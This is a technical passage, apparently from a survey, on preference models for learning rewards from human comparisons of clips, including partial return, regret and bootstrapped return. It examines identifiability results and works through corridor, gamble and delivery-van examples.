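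The algorithm also departed from the pure logistic rule. The team assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = 0.9 \cdot \text{logistic}\big(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)\big) + 0.05$$

The prediction can then never go above 0.95 or below 0.05. The paper's reason for this is that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better. Suppose the learned sums differ by 10 and the person chooses the lower-scoring clip by mistake. Without the allowance for random answers, this choice adds 10 to the loss, and the gradient on every step's reward is almost as large as it can be. With the allowance, it adds about 3, and the gradient is nearly zero.

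They trained three reward networks instead of one, each on its own random sample of the answers, then normalized and averaged their outputs. They also used the networks to choose which pairs of clips to ask people about. The algorithm drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the networks' predictions differed most. The team called this method a crude approximation and found that it did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks.

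They also stopped episodes from ending at variable times. Normally, a simulated robot's episode stops when it falls over, so the agent can learn that falling matters even if it never sees a reward. The team replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. As a side effect, the constant that comparisons leave undetermined no longer mattered much, because an agent that cannot shorten or prolong an episode collects that constant at every step whatever it does.

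Human answers were between 50% and 100% as efficient as a program's error-free answers on every robot task except Ant. On Ant, people did better than the program, apparently because the team had told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

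The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on the program's answers came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained on the true score. The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

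The team also used 800 answers to train a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train an Enduro car to keep level with other cars. They estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### Where the sum came from

Christiano and colleagues give no separate argument for summing the rewards in a segment. They define preferences as "generated by" a reward function if the person prefers whichever segment has the larger sum, and note that an agent serving such a person should collect a high total reward. A reinforcement-learning agent already maximizes a sum of rewards, so modeling the person's preferences with a sum makes reward learning consistent with policy training. However, the agent's sum also includes future rewards beyond the second or two that a segment covers.

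The experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used environments that couldn't be reset to arbitrary states, so the two clips in a pair usually started from different states. The paper says this "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons". A clip of a robot that is already upright and a clip of one getting up from the floor differ not only in how well the robot moves but also in how good its starting position was. The paper reports that the algorithm worked despite this, even when the raters knew nothing about the algorithm.

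However, the raters' instructions closely matched the model. For the robot tasks, the team told them, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For Atari, the team added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation or whether one agent had more lives left. If an agent was already dead when the clip started, raters were to treat the clip as average play. If they saw it die, they were to treat the clip as definitely bad. Raters who followed these rules would ignore the value of the starting state, which the partial return also leaves out.

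Another rule, for a robot arm reaching for a target, was that staying at an intermediate distance is better than being near for part of the time and far for the rest. A sum of rewards can reproduce this if the penalty grows faster than the distance. With a squared penalty, the rewards for distances of 0 and 2 total −4, while those for distances of 1 and 1 total −2.

So the good results show that the model can work when raters have been told to judge roughly as it assumes. They are much weaker evidence that people would judge clips that way without such instructions.

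### Follow-up work and simulated labellers

Later researchers kept the idea of fitting a reward to comparisons but changed much of the method around the formula. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they used the demonstrations to pre-train the agent and added them to the preference data, assuming that a human's trajectory is always better than the agent's. This is a strong assumption when rewards are summed over short clips. A skilled player may spend two seconds lining up a shot while the agent scores by luck, and the reward model would still be trained to give the player's clip the larger sum.

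*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes PEBBLE (2021) as a follow-up to the 2017 method that adds an initial stage, in which the agent practises visiting a wide range of states before anyone judges its behaviour. As a result, the early clips show more than an untrained robot's twitching.

Researchers often use programs instead of people to compare clips in these experiments, because human answers are slow to collect and comparing algorithms takes many runs. Christiano and colleagues used a program they called a synthetic oracle, which always picked the clip with the larger sum of true rewards, or declared a tie if the sums were equal. This is the partial-return model with the temperature set to zero. Other simulated labellers add noise by drawing each answer from the logistic rule.

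Experiments in which a program answers the preference queries can show which algorithm needs fewer answers or handles noisy ones better, but not whether the partial-return model describes people, because the program is built to follow that model. It always labels the two walks from cell 5 a tie. An algorithm that predicts a preference for the walk toward the goal would be wrong about that label every time, even if nearly everyone has that preference. A benchmark built on such labels therefore favours the partial-return model over any rival that fits people better.

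Making the program more fallible does not remove the problem if it still scores clips by their summed rewards. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, gives the same summed-reward formula and notes that it amounts to assuming a noisy teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model. The paper warns that the learning algorithm could infer preferences poorly because it has no information about how irrational or biased its teacher is, and suggests that future work approximate the teacher's irrationality.

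### Still the default

Recent papers still use the model, often without defending it. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, describe a common pipeline that includes fitting a model such as Bradley-Terry to features accumulated over a trajectory. They drop the assumption that the algorithm can observe the true state, which may include a user's beliefs and goals, and prove bounds on the resulting error in the learned reward. The bounds still rely on the Bradley-Terry model and on accumulated features.

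In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people answer 350 questions about a simulated off-road robot and give a reason, such as "safe clearance", for each choice. They also applied the logistic rule to summed rewards, but they discounted the rewards, with a listed discount factor of 0.9. A step 22 places into the clip therefore counts about a tenth as much as the first one, which is a strange way to judge a drive that ends at a goal. Ignoring the value of the starting state did no harm, however, because both clips in each pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. Adding the learned reward to the task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The comparison was with the task reward alone, so we can't tell whether another preference model would have done better.

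Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry model on summed rewards "standard in RLHF" and use it, but they decline to use it to simulate answers about short segments. Hatgis-Kessell had worked on the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, which found that people's choices depend more on how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best ones than on its summed reward. Simulating answers on that basis would have required working out the best decisions in several complicated tasks, including insulin dosing and traffic control, which was impractical.

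Instead, they had the program compare whole trajectories by their sums of reward. They argue that because these trajectories begin and end in the same state, the value of what lies outside them cancels, and comparing the sums gives the same answers as a model that includes that value. However, each answer then has to be spread over many more steps. A trajectory in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, and the team suspects that this difficulty caused some of the noise in their results.

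## Identifiability: what the comparisons cannot reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that an algorithm sometimes can't work out what people want, even if they choose exactly as the partial-return model assumes and answer any number of questions. This is because two reward functions with opposite optimal behaviour can produce exactly the same answers.

### The test

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if the preferences it generates always contain enough information to recover the set of best policies. To test a model, they fix a task, a segment length, a true reward function and a discount factor, then use the model to generate infinitely many preferences for every possible pair of segments of that length. Next, they find the reward functions and discount factors that together minimize cross-entropy loss on those preferences under the same model. Every such solution must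 have the same best policies as the true reward, and this must hold for every task, reward and segment length, so a single counterexample shows that the model is not identifiable.

With unlimited answers, a reward function minimizes the loss only if it reproduces every choice probability. The test is therefore whether two reward functions can give the same probability for every pair of segments but have different best policies.

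This standard is lenient in one respect, since any reward with the same best policies as the true one, such as a rescaled version of it, will do.

If two reward functions give the same probabilities for all pairs, they also give the same probabilities for any 700 pairs. A reward function that can't be identified from unlimited data therefore can't be identified from finite data either, and collecting more answers won't help. This may still do no harm if the fitting procedure happens to settle on a good solution. Even when the reward function can be identified from unlimited data, learning it may take an impractical number of answers.

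### A gamble

In Knox and colleagues' first counterexample, an agent makes one choice before the episode ends. It can take a safe action, which earns 0, or a risky one, which has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a fixed amount. If the win is 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the win is 9, the risky action loses 0.5 on average, so the safe action is better.

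Now suppose a person compares the three possible segments by their partial returns and never makes a mistake. The person prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is 11 or 9. These preferences would be the same even if the win were 0.01 or a million, so no number of comparisons can show which action is better.

The answers give only the order of the outcomes, but choosing between gambles requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. One solution is to ask about gambles directly, for example whether the person would rather have the safe outcome or a coin toss between the win and the loss. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, proves that comparisons between gambles determine the reward closely enough to recover the best policy. But a video clip shows only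 one outcome of a gamble, so this would require a different kind of question from the usual comparison of clips.

The problem can arise even in a task with no randomness. Suppose an agent can quit immediately for a reward of −10, or finish a job that takes two steps. If each step has a reward of −4, finishing gives a total of −8 and is better than quitting. If each step has a reward of −6, finishing gives −12 and quitting is better. In both cases, a person who compares one-step segments without error prefers a working step to quitting. Two-step segments would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for any fixed segment length, using a path one step longer than the segments.

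In simulations on 30 small grid worlds with error-free answers, the partial-return model produced near-optimal policies more often as segments grew from 1 to 20 steps. The rank correlation between segment length and success averaged 0.80.

Research often uses error-free answers, although it is unrealistic to expect them from people. Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic oracle that gave error-free answers, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a method that learns a reward function from noiseless preferences by solving a linear program.

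### What mistakes reveal

With logistic noise, an algorithm given unlimited answers could work out the size of the gamble's win from how often the person chooses the safe outcome over it. The person does so more often when the win is smaller. At a temperature of 1, this happens about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is 11 (a probability of $1/(1 + e^{11})$) and about once in 8,100 if the win is 9.

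*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends this reasoning to several experts who differ in reliability. The experts' choice frequencies determine the differences in return up to a common scale if a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories. An expert who answers at random provides no information about these differences.

In practice, a win of 11 is hard to tell from a win of 9. In 10,000 answers to the win-or-safe question, we would expect 0.2 mistakes if the win is 11 and 1.2 if it is 9. Even if it is 9, there is a 29% chance of seeing no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues collected only 5,500 answers for an entire Atari game.

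Random answers make a win worth 11 even harder to distinguish from one worth 9. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they choose the safe outcome over the win in 5.0015% of comparisons when the win is worth 11 and 5.0111% when it is worth 9. The standard error of the measured rate would shrink to the size of that difference only after about five million answers.

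A more erratic person would be easier to learn from. At a temperature of 10, the person prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73.1% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe outcome 75.0% of the time if the win is 11, and 71.1% if it is 9. The risky action is better whenever the person prefers the win to the safe outcome more often than they prefer the safe outcome to the loss, so the algorithm can identify the better action from these two frequencies without being given the temperature. About 4,000 answers to each question would make the gap between the frequencies twice its standard error.

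The model can recover the best action only because people make mistakes, and only if those mistakes follow the logistic curve closely. Researchers usually add noise to a preference model to allow for human error, and Knox and colleagues call relying on that noise for information "an undesirable crutch". Proofs about finite data often assume that no comparison is very lopsided. For example, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) assumes that every return lies between 0 and a fixed bound, which limits how much the returns of two trajectories can differ.

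Knox and colleagues also tested the partial-return model on simulated gambles. They built small grid worlds with one safe exit worth 50 and one or more risky exits that gave a win or a loss with equal probability. In each condition, they fitted the model to 3,000 comparisons in each of ten grid worlds and used the same model to generate the answers.

| Win | Loss | Average of the risky exit | Near-optimal, error-free answers | Near-optimal, logistic answers |
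|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Regret measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best ones. A preference model based on regret succeeded in all ten grid worlds in every condition when it was trained on preferences generated by the same model.

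With a win of 1,000, noise didn't help the partial-return model, because a person following the logistic rule would practically never choose 50 over 1,000. Noise did help in the last row, but not through mistakes about the win, since choosing 50 over 100 is also astronomically unlikely at a temperature of 1. The model's success there may depend on how far the fitting procedure widened each gap before it stopped. The table shows that the failure occurs in practice, but ten grid worlds per condition are too few to estimate reliably how often.

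### Which changes go undetected

For each type of data, Skalse and colleagues ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. If none of those changes affects the best policy, the data are enough to find it, even though they don't determine the reward.

| Unlimited comparisons between | Changes to the reward that go undetected | Enough for the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
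| Segments of every length, logistic noise | Only changes to transitions that can't happen | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, logistic noise | Reward shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start state; changes to transitions the agent can't reach | Yes, wherever the agent can go |
| Segments of every length, no noise | Rescaling always; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not always |
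| Lotteries over whole trajectories, no noise | The same as for whole trajectories with noise, plus rescaling | Yes, wherever the agent can go |

The first row seems to contradict the results of Knox and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model fails in other ways even with logistic noise. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, treat the discount factor as known, and set the reward after the end of an episode to zero. Each assumption supplies information that an ordinary set of equal-length comparisons may not contain.

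### Episodes that end at different times

Adding 2 to the reward for every step in the corridor leaves all comparisons of equal-length walks unchanged but makes it optimal to avoid the goal forever. Under the partial-return model, these comparisons therefore cannot identify the best policy, even with logistic noise.

The corridor is a variable-horizon task, meaning that episodes from the same state can end after different numbers of steps. The constant matters for this reason, since an agent that can't change an episode's length collects the same total from the constant whatever it does. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, adding a constant $c$ is a form of reward shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. This equivalence doesn't hold in a task with terminal states, because $\Phi$ has to be zero there.

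Subtracting a constant from every reward can be just as harmful. Knox and colleagues used a task in which a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses 1 for each ordinary step. Either event ends the episode. Suppose the van is one step from a sheep and six steps from its destination. Driving to the destination earns 45. If we subtract 25 from every reward, the same route earns −105 and hitting the sheep earns −75, so the best policy is to hit the sheep.

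One remedy is to give every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did in their experiments, but this tends to slow training. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and imitating demonstrations, episodes with variable endings tend to speed up reinforcement learning because the agent spends less time in situations where its actions no longer matter. With a fixed length, for example, a robot that has fallen over and can't get up stays on the ground until the episode ends.

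The library nevertheless warns against variable horizons, and *imitation* (2022), the paper that introduced the library, says that such horizons have confounded earlier evaluations. In the corridor, for example, an algorithm that learned nothing from the comparisons and gave every step the same negative reward would still produce a perfect policy. An experimenter who looked only at the agent's performance would think the algorithm had learned what people wanted.

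Another remedy keeps the variable endings but includes the time after an episode ends. Once the agent reaches the goal, it stays there and receives a reward the designer fixes at zero. The training data then include segments that end early. In the corridor, one such segment starts in cell 1 and reaches the goal in one step. Under the true reward, this segment is chosen over the walk from cell 5 to cell 3 with probability 0.73. If every step earned +1 instead, the totals would be 1 and 2 and the probability would fall to 0.27, so the two rewards can now be distinguished from the comparisons.

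Knox and colleagues needed this remedy for their own data. They asked people to compare three-step segments from the delivery task. In their first batch of 1,437 answers, both segments in a pair always had the same number of steps before the end of the episode. When they fitted a reward function to these answers with the partial-return model, the resulting policy scored −12.7 on a scale where acting at random scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. When they used the regret model on the same answers, the policy scored 0.999.

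They then collected more comparisons to help the partial-return model. They made some of these by pairing a segment that ended the episode with a copy shifted one or two steps earlier, filling the gap after the ending with dummy steps. With all 1,812 answers, both models produced near-optimal policies. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the partial-return model's score went back to −12.7.

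People may not answer as the partial-return model assumes, so this experiment alone can't show whether its result comes from the missing constant or from the model describing human choices poorly. But simulations in which the answers did follow the model gave a similar result. Across 100 generated grid worlds, removing early endings made the partial-return model do worse but made no apparent difference to the regret model.

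Fixing the reward at zero after the task ends adds an assumption that the comparisons don't support. Knox and colleagues point out that people may value the time after a task, for instance because the robot is then free to do another job. Such a person may prefer the early finish more strongly than the model allows, and the algorithm would misestimate the penalty for each step.

Other researchers have set the constant implicitly, by shifting the learned rewards to average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, or by limiting the rewards' range or penalizing large values. Knox and colleagues object that these papers don't discuss what such choices assume about people's wishes. In the corridor, shifting the average to zero would change the reward per step from −1 to 0, and the agent would have no reason to go to the goal.

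Absolute judgements could also help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies rewards for language-model responses, with normally distributed noise whose size can vary between responses. Comparisons alone do not determine the constant or the scale in that model. Adding judgements about whether each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds determines both the average reward and the spread. For an agent in a corridor, though, a threshold such as "good enough" would determine the right constant only if it related the value of taking another step to the value of stopping.

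### Segments of one step

The discount factor cannot be identified from comparisons between one-step segments. Each segment's only reward has a weight of $\gamma^0 = 1$, so $\gamma$ disappears from the discounted sum. Two people with the same rewards but different discount factors would answer every comparison with the same probabilities.

Two discount factors that fit the same one-step comparisons may still lead to different best policies. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 immediately and stop, or collect 0 for two steps and then 3. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth $0.81 \times 3 = 2.43$, so the agent should wait. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth 0.75, so the agent should take the 1. One-step comparisons with logistic noise can show that the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, but not which of these policies the person would want.

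Neither logistic noise nor more comparisons of the same kind solve this problem. Researchers have to either supply the discount factor along with the data, as Skalse and colleagues assume, or show people longer segments. In a two-step segment, the second reward has a weight of $\gamma$, so changing the discount factor can change the predicted choices.

Knox and colleagues (2023) describe a case where the discount factor doesn't matter. If people's answers follow regret, the algorithm may fit the optimal advantage function. This function is never positive, so an agent that uses it as a reward can get at most zero from any state onward, and it gets zero by always taking the best action. The future therefore contributes $\gamma \times 0$ to the value of each action, whatever $\gamma$ is. This holds for the exact optimal advantage, but the maximum of a fitted approximation may not be zero.

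### Why regret passes

The regret model instead scores the decision and ignores the luck that followed, so both outcomes of the risky action have the same regret. The preferences of a person who follows the model without error therefore change exactly when the best action does. If the win is 11, the risky action is best, and the person prefers either of its outcomes, even the loss of 10, to the safe outcome. If the win is 9, the safe action is best, and the person prefers its outcome to either risky one.

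Knox and colleagues prove in general that, with unlimited answers based on regret, any reward function that minimizes the loss has the same best policies as the true reward. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are best actions and positive regret otherwise. A reward function that minimizes the loss must rank all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward, so the same segments have zero regret under both. Together, these segments contain every best action in every state, so the two reward functions agree on all the best actions and therefore on the best policies.

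The argument holds as long as people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and choose equally often between segments with equal regret, even if their noise isn't logistic. Adding a constant to the reward can't change the best actions without also changing preferences, because any change in the best actions changes which segments have the minimum regret of zero. The partial return has no equivalent of this fixed minimum, and the segments it ranks highest may contain bad decisions that turned out well.

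The theorem assumes a lot about the person, who has to recognize good decisions even when they turn out badly. In a one-step comparison, a person who follows the model without error is reporting which action is best. Knox and colleagues accept that people will be less able to judge decisions this way where they have less expertise. The proof also assumes that the data include every possible segment and that the algorithm can consider every possible reward function and compute regret exactly. In large tasks, none of these conditions will hold.

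*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) repeats the conclusion that regret has better identifiability properties than partial return. This is true for finding the best policy in the task where people gave their answers, but partial return can do better when the learned reward is used in a different task. Skalse and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the optimal advantage function cannot reveal some changes to the reward, including any that move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

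In the gamble, a win of 11 and a loss of 10 average 0.5, but so do a win of 1 and a loss of 0. The optimal advantages are the same, so a person who follows the regret model would give the same answers under either reward, with or without noise. Suppose the true reward is the first and the learned reward is the second, and an agent uses the learned reward in a setting where the chance of winning is only 10%. The agent takes the gamble because it gains 0.1 on average under the learned reward, although it loses 7.9 under the true one.

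Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. The ambiguity disappears if the reward can't depend on the next state. It also doesn't arise in comparisons based on partial return with logistic noise, because the person judges the win and the loss separately. Enough comparisons would reveal that the loss is 10, and the agent would play safe. But at a temperature of 1, a person chooses the loss over the safe outcome only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

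## Regret and other scores that look beyond the segment

Under a score that stops at the end of the clip, the car about to hit the brick wall scores higher than the one that escapes with a scrape, because it has not yet lost any reward. To address this, several researchers keep the logistic choice rule but add to the score an estimate of what follows the clip. These researchers disagree about whose estimate to use.

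### Regret

Knox and colleagues score a segment by its regret, which is the return that its decisions gave away. In an environment without randomness, the regret of one step is the value of the old state minus the sum of the reward received and the value of the new state, $V^*(s_t) - [r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})]$. When these are added up over a segment, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_L)\big)$$

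Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100, a scrape gives −5 and everything else gives 0. The first car starts in safety, with a value of 0, and ends where it can't avoid the crash, with a value of −100. Its regret is 0 − (0 + (−100)) = 100. The second car starts where even the best driving leads to a scrape, so its starting value is −5. It scrapes, receives the −5 and ends in safety, with a value of 0. Its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

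Lower regret is better, so the two segments swap places inside the logistic function:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

The formula also breaks the tie in the corridor. From cell 3, a walk of two steps away from the goal ends in cell 5 and has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. A walk of two steps toward the goal ends in cell 1 and has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. The model predicts a 0.98 probability that a person prefers the walk toward the goal.

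| Two steps | Partial return | Value of the last cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cell 3 to cell 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| From cell 3 to cell 5 | −2 | −5 | 4 |
| From cell 9 to cell 7 | −2 | −7 | 0 |
| Into the end wall from cell 10, twice | −2 | −10 | 2 |

The regret model predicts a tie between the walk from cell 9 to cell 7 and the walk from cell 3 to cell 1 because neither contains a mistake, even though the first ends much farther from the goal. It also predicts a 0.88 probability that a person will prefer bumping into the wall twice to walking from cell 3 to cell 5, because the agent has no steps to retrace after the bumps.

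Regret and partial return give identical predictions in the special case where there is no randomness and both segments start in the same state and end the episode. The starting values then cancel, and the final values are zero. For example, a direct walk from cell 5 to the goal has a partial return of −5 and a regret of 0. A walk with one detour has a partial return of −7 and a regret of 2, so the two walks differ by 2 under either score.

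### Good decisions and good luck

When outcomes depend on chance, the formula above blames the agent for bad luck and credits it for good luck. Knox and colleagues remove this effect by adding a correction at each step, $[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, which is the difference between how the step turned out and how it would turn out on average. Most of the terms cancel, leaving the negated sum of optimal advantages:

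$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Without the correction, the score is the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus the value of the end state minus the value of the start state. This is the negative of the deterministic regret. The scores with and without the correction rank segments identically when outcomes are deterministic, but can rank them differently when outcomes depend on chance, as with a lottery ticket.

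Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a one in ten chance of winning 10, and the episode ends after the draw. Buying the ticket loses 1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy it.

| What happens in the segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket wins | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Ticket loses | −2 | −2 | 1 |

If people judge by the change in expected return, they will almost always prefer the winning ticket to no ticket. If they judge by regret, they will prefer no ticket with probability 0.73 and be indifferent between the winning and losing tickets.

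Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge a decision by its quality or by how it turned out, and that training or the wording of the question can push them toward either. They suggest the change in expected return as a model for people who judge by outcomes, but their proof that regret identifies the best policies does not apply to it. In a task with chance, error-free answers based on the change in expected return, like those based on partial return, rank outcomes without showing which gambles are worth taking.

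In their experiment with people, regret fitted the choices better than partial return did. The task had no randomness, so this is evidence that people look beyond the segment, but not that they would still judge a decision good if bad luck spoiled its outcome.

### What the person expects to happen next

Regret uses the true value of each state under the best policy. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that a person can only use the values they believe in. They propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own estimate $\tilde{V}$ of the reward still to come:

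$$B(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + \tilde{V}(s_L)$$

In one example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows the robot taking a single step to the left edge, and the other shows it taking two steps toward the treasure. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so the partial-return model predicts a preference for the shorter clip regardless of what the person believes. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will probably prefer the longer clip. But a person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer the step to the left.

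The same mistake is possible in the corridor. Suppose a person believes that the wall behind cell 10 is a door to the goal. From cell 8, moving two steps away from the goal gives a reward of −2 and ends in cell 10, which the person thinks is one step from the goal, so the bootstrapped return is −3. Moving two steps toward the goal also gives −2 but ends in cell 6, which the person thinks is five steps from the goal through the door, so the bootstrapped return is −7. The person prefers the segment that ends at the wall with probability 0.98.

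Suppose a learner is given the fact that the wall is solid and uses the regret model, with the assumption that the person also knows this. The person's answers came from a false belief about the wall, but the learner can fit them only by inferring a reward at the far end of the corridor. An agent trained on that reward would walk to the wall and push against it.

A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can avoid this by fitting two functions to the answers, one for rewards and one for the person's expectations. It can tell them apart because a clip's score includes the reward at every step but the expectation only at the end. If one clip goes from cell 9 to cell 10 and another goes from cell 8 to cell 10, the person's estimate for cell 10 cancels. The scores differ by one step's penalty, and the person prefers the shorter clip with probability 0.73 whether or not they believe in the door.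 Comparisons like this determine the rewards, and the learner can attribute whatever the rewards don't explain to the person's beliefs. The agent then plans with the learned reward and the correct map.

Marklund and Van Roy support the model with two axioms about trajectories that never end:

1. Some reward function captures what the person wants. Given two lotteries over infinite trajectories, the person prefers the one with the higher expected total reward.
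2. The person judges a clip by imagining how it continues. There is some policy and some set of rules for the environment, right or wrong, such that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer its imagined continuation.

Their Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, some reward function and value estimate together produce bootstrapped returns that match all the person's preferences between clips. Second, in any pair that does this, the reward function also gives the person's preferences between the infinite lotteries, even if the learned value estimate has many errors.

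The proof subtracts the average reward in the imagined future from each reward. The person's beliefs affect that average, but this only shifts every step's reward by the same constant. The constant doesn't matter on infinite trajectories, but the theorem would apply to the corridor only if the trajectory included the time after reaching the goal.

The second axiom is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because it requires a person to imagine the same policy taking over after every clip. Someone who watches a clumsy robot and a graceful one, and expects each to carry on as before, violates it. The person must also expect that policy to lead to the same long-run mix of states wherever it starts, so they can't believe that a mistake has permanent consequences, such as a robot breaking and never working again.

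Marklund and Van Roy also claim that their model is more robust than its rivals when we don't know how people choose. A person who uses partial return is a special case with $\tilde{V} = 0$ everywhere, so the bootstrapped model still recovers the right reward. Such a person can technically violate the second axiom, so the paper adds a fictitious state in which nothing more happens and treats the person as if they imagined every clip ending there.

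A learner that assumes regret can learn a bad policy when people actually judge segments by partial return. Suppose the reward is -0.1 for each step spent staying in a good state, 0 for moving from there to a bad state, and -1 for each step in the bad state. A person who compares one-step clips by partial return will tend to prefer the move. The learner will infer that moving is the better decision and send the agent into the bad state.

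If people judge by regret and understand the environment, the bootstrapped model can again succeed by treating the optimal advantages as rewards. If they judge by regret but misunderstand it, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover what they want. These results also assume unlimited answers.

Finite data are more of a problem. In a simulation, two programs stood in for people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game, even though the learner only had to find rewards and values for 25 cells. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by removing all pairs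 of clips that ended in the same cell. Multiplying the value estimates by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning further, and making all clips end in the same cell sped it up.

### What each score requires

Bootstrapped return and regret also treat the starting position differently. For a person with accurate expectations, the walk from cell 9 to cell 7 has a bootstrapped return of −9, and the walk from cell 3 to cell 5 has one of −7. The bootstrapped return model therefore gives a probability of 0.88 that the person prefers the second walk, which moves away from the goal but ends closer to it. The regret model gives a probability of 0.98 that they prefer the first. Marklund and Van Roy mention that their model could include a term for the starting state, which would make the change in expected return another special case of their model.

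The regret model relies on the strongest assumption about what people know. Knox and colleagues compare it to the assumption in much imitation learning work that people can at least approximately demonstrate the best behaviour. To test the model under imperfect conditions, they designed their delivery task so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find. Marklund and Van Roy reply that people want help from AI systems partly when they can't work out the best decision themselves.

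In chess, for instance, a person may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, although they only want to win. A learner that assumes the partial-return model would treat the capture as a reward in itself, and the agent might then try to capture queens even when this makes it less likely to win. With the bootstrapped model, the learner can instead treat the capture as something the person expects to help them win.

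This flexibility requires the learner to estimate a second function from the same answers. Partial return needs neither that function nor a well-informed person, but it assumes that people ignore whatever they expect to happen after the clip.

In the 2017 robot experiments, the learned rewards seemed to credit behaviour that leads to reward later, even though the judge was a program that ignored everything outside the clip. A learned reward can therefore pick up future success even when the judge does not look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy cite these experiments as a sign that people look ahead, but the Enduro result is more relevant because the judges there were people, and they rewarded progress toward passing another car.

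### Approximating regret

Knox and colleagues approximate regret with successor features, a technique that separates what a policy does from how much reward it earns. This avoids solving the whole task again after every training update.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. For a given policy, the successor features $\psi^\pi(s)$ are the total amount of each feature that the policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onward. The policy's value is then $\psi^\pi(s) \cdot w$. The learner calculates the successor features of a fixed set of policies once and approximates the value under the best policy by the best value in the set:

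$$V^*(s) \approx \max_{\pi}\, \psi^\pi(s) \cdot w$$

In the corridor, a single feature that counts steps is enough. From cell 4, a policy that walks straight to the goal takes 4 steps, and a policy that tosses a coin in every cell takes 68 on average. With a reward of −1 per step, their values are −4 and −68, so the estimate is the higher value, −4. If training changes the reward to −3 per step, the estimate becomes −12 after one multiplication, with no new planning.

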